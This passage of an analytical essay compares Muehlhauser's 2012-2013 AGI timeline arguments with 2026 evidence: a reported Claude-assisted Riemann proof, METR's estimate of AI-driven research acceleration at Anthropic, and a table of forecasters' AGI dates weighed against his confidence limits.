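Muehlhauser doubted that more hardware would supply missing ideas, and proving the Riemann hypothesis was one of his examples of unpredictable insight. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the hypothesis with Claude's help. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #196*, treated the result as established and identified the mathematician as Levent Alpoge. He also reported that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

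If the proof stands, it came far later than Hilbert expected, but it also weakens the distinction between grind and insight. If companies can get new ideas by running more computation, a trend in computation is a better guide to AI progress than Muehlhauser thought. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a computer can check a proof faster than anyone can check a new research direction.

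A race set off by a "Sputnik moment" comes closest to what happened, out of the four accelerators in Muehlhauser's essay, though companies and investors led it rather than the governments he had imagined. Mother Jones notes that recent progress came alongside huge infusions of money and computing power that may not continue. The spending also made the end of Moore's law less of an obstacle, since a company can buy more computation even if the price stops falling. The explanations given here for recent progress do not rely on brain science, quantum computers or enhanced scientists.

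The 2012 chapter also named the automation of science as an accelerator. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how far AI research itself had been automated. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and roughly estimated that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

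This evidence is hard to weigh because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR warned that the index behind the estimate covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own progress. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR, which saw the internal data, was confident that faster growth in computation was not the cause.

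METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computation or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind several times during the study. This is some evidence that the easy discoveries won't run out soon, but it doesn't cover the decades that Muehlhauser was considering.

Chalmers and Hutter thought disinclination was the most likely obstacle, and it did appear. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI abandoned the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Even so, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November. According to Zvi in *AI #197*, Amodei published a second essay in December with proposals for legislation. By then, reluctance had delayed particular models but had not stopped the field.

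### Muehlhauser's later work and what people now forecast

After leaving MIRI, Muehlhauser studied AI timelines again for the foundation Open Philanthropy. GiveWell published the first version of this study in October 2015, and he updated it three times in 2016. In a copy on Coefficient Giving's website, he admits that he did no literature search, because he had followed this small field closely since 2011 and thought he knew where the best work was. He credited much of the recent work to Katja Grace and Paul Christiano.

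In that study he was mainly interested in what machines could do, not how they would do it. He thought abilities were probably easier to forecast than technical solutions, because there is more economic incentive to achieve a given ability than to use any one method. His emphasis was different in 2013, when he compared predicting AI to predicting when mathematicians would solve Hilbert's problems. Forecasters who follow the later advice can extrapolate what AI systems do without knowing which ideas are missing, as people do with METR's trend. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, then explained a term that many forecasters now use instead of "human-level AI".

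Forecasters have since added more milestones. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher", a system so capable that a company would rather keep it and have no human researchers than give it up and employ the world's best human team. The group also forecasts AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could therefore automate all white-collar work. This milestone is the closest to the 2012 chapter's definition, though it requires more than matching ordinary humans.

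The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), using a definition of AGI that requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks for the date of the "first general AI system". In his essay for Forethought, Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, who forecasts the full automation of remote work.

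| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Erdil, as cited by Ord | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

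The panel's date assumes that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that AGI exists, which makes it earlier than an unconditional estimate would be. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance. Together, the two figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

The leaders of AI companies have given earlier dates than most of these forecasters. In early 2025 Amodei expected AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought people would look back and date AGI's creation to around the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, perhaps to that model. Both men run companies that gain from such expectations, but they also know about models that outsiders haven't seen.

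Brockman's claim relied partly on tests that don't establish it. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, but 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software. The foundation that runs the benchmark said that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of work in fields such as law, biology, finance and chip design, on which the best model scored 12%. AGI had not arrived under the 2012 definition, which covers virtually all domains of interest.

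### Whether the field is taxiing

Fallenstein and Mennen's formula was meant to apply only until taxiing began, and some forecasters now write as if they can already see how much progress remains. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways, and the answers fell within about a year and a half of each other:

| Method | Forecast |
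|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match their estimate of AI's current contribution | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's ability to choose good research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the methods use information from Anthropic. METR's assessment influenced the forecast most, and outsiders cannot inspect most of its key evidence. The group published quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

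Forecasts from the AI 2027 group have also been unstable. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In November the group estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November.

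Other observers were surprised too. Zvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Zvi changed his own view only slightly, because he thought the companies' statements had already suggested this.

People who could see how much work remained would not revise their estimates this much in three months, and well-informed people would not differ by decades. By Fallenstein and Mennen's definition, the field had probably not started taxiing by late 2026, although some people in it thought they could see how much remained. This is only a weak test of the formula, because it gave taxiing a 20% chance of starting before 2027 if the count begins in 1956 and the exponent is 1.

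The alternative is that AGI arrives before anyone clearly sees it coming. OpenAI's monthly figures might provide some warning if other companies published comparable ones. OpenAI's figures already show which parts of research depend most on people. Agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. A steady rise in the lowest figures would be the kind of signpost Horowitz and Tetlock recommended, though it would not show how much of the work falls outside the measured tasks.

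### Who would now exceed the 2013 limit

Amodei's forecast now exceeds Muehlhauser's 70% limit for AI before 2043, if his "geniuses" count as human-level AI. So do the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, barring a slowdown. Even someone at the bottom of their range, with a 35% chance before 2028, would reach 88% by 2043 with a falling hazard rate. Someone who shares the Metaculus median of 2032 would reach 73% by 2043 with a falling hazard rate and 84% with a constant one.

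Other forecasts still leave wide uncertainty about whether AI will arrive by 2043. Erdil and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance below 50%. Ord's median of 2038 and his wide interval imply a chance of about 58%.

The Pareto formula now gives a 20% chance of AGI before 2043. To justify exceeding the limit, a forecaster who starts from that figure needs evidence about ten times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. To reach 95%, she needs evidence nearly eighty times as likely.

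A factor of ten is easy to defend. AI systems that complete nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks would have been surprising in 2026 if AGI were a century away, and somewhat surprising if it were forty years away. A factor of eighty is much harder to defend, because it requires nearly ruling out the world Naam describes, in which AI performs impressively on checkable tasks but improves slowly at ordinary, messy work. METR's results on judgement and the low scores on GDPx are compatible with that world.

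None of the forecasters in the table now exceeds Muehlhauser's limit on confidence in a late date. He ruled out 70% confidence that AGI would arrive after 2113, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel leaves at most about a 20% chance of AGI after 2100. Aaronson had made the best-known case for a wait of thousands of years. In November 2026, according to Zvi, he summed up his thoughts on AI's run of mathematical proofs as "HOLY SHIT", four times over. The remark doesn't include a timeline, but it suggests that he no longer expects so long a wait.

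Someone who accepts the case for early AGI could still keep to the 2013 limit if she expects a deliberate slowdown. If she gives AGI an 88% chance by 2043 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance that governments or companies will delay it past that date, her overall estimate is 66%. Her forecast then depends more on whether people will choose to stop AI than on how fast it could improve.
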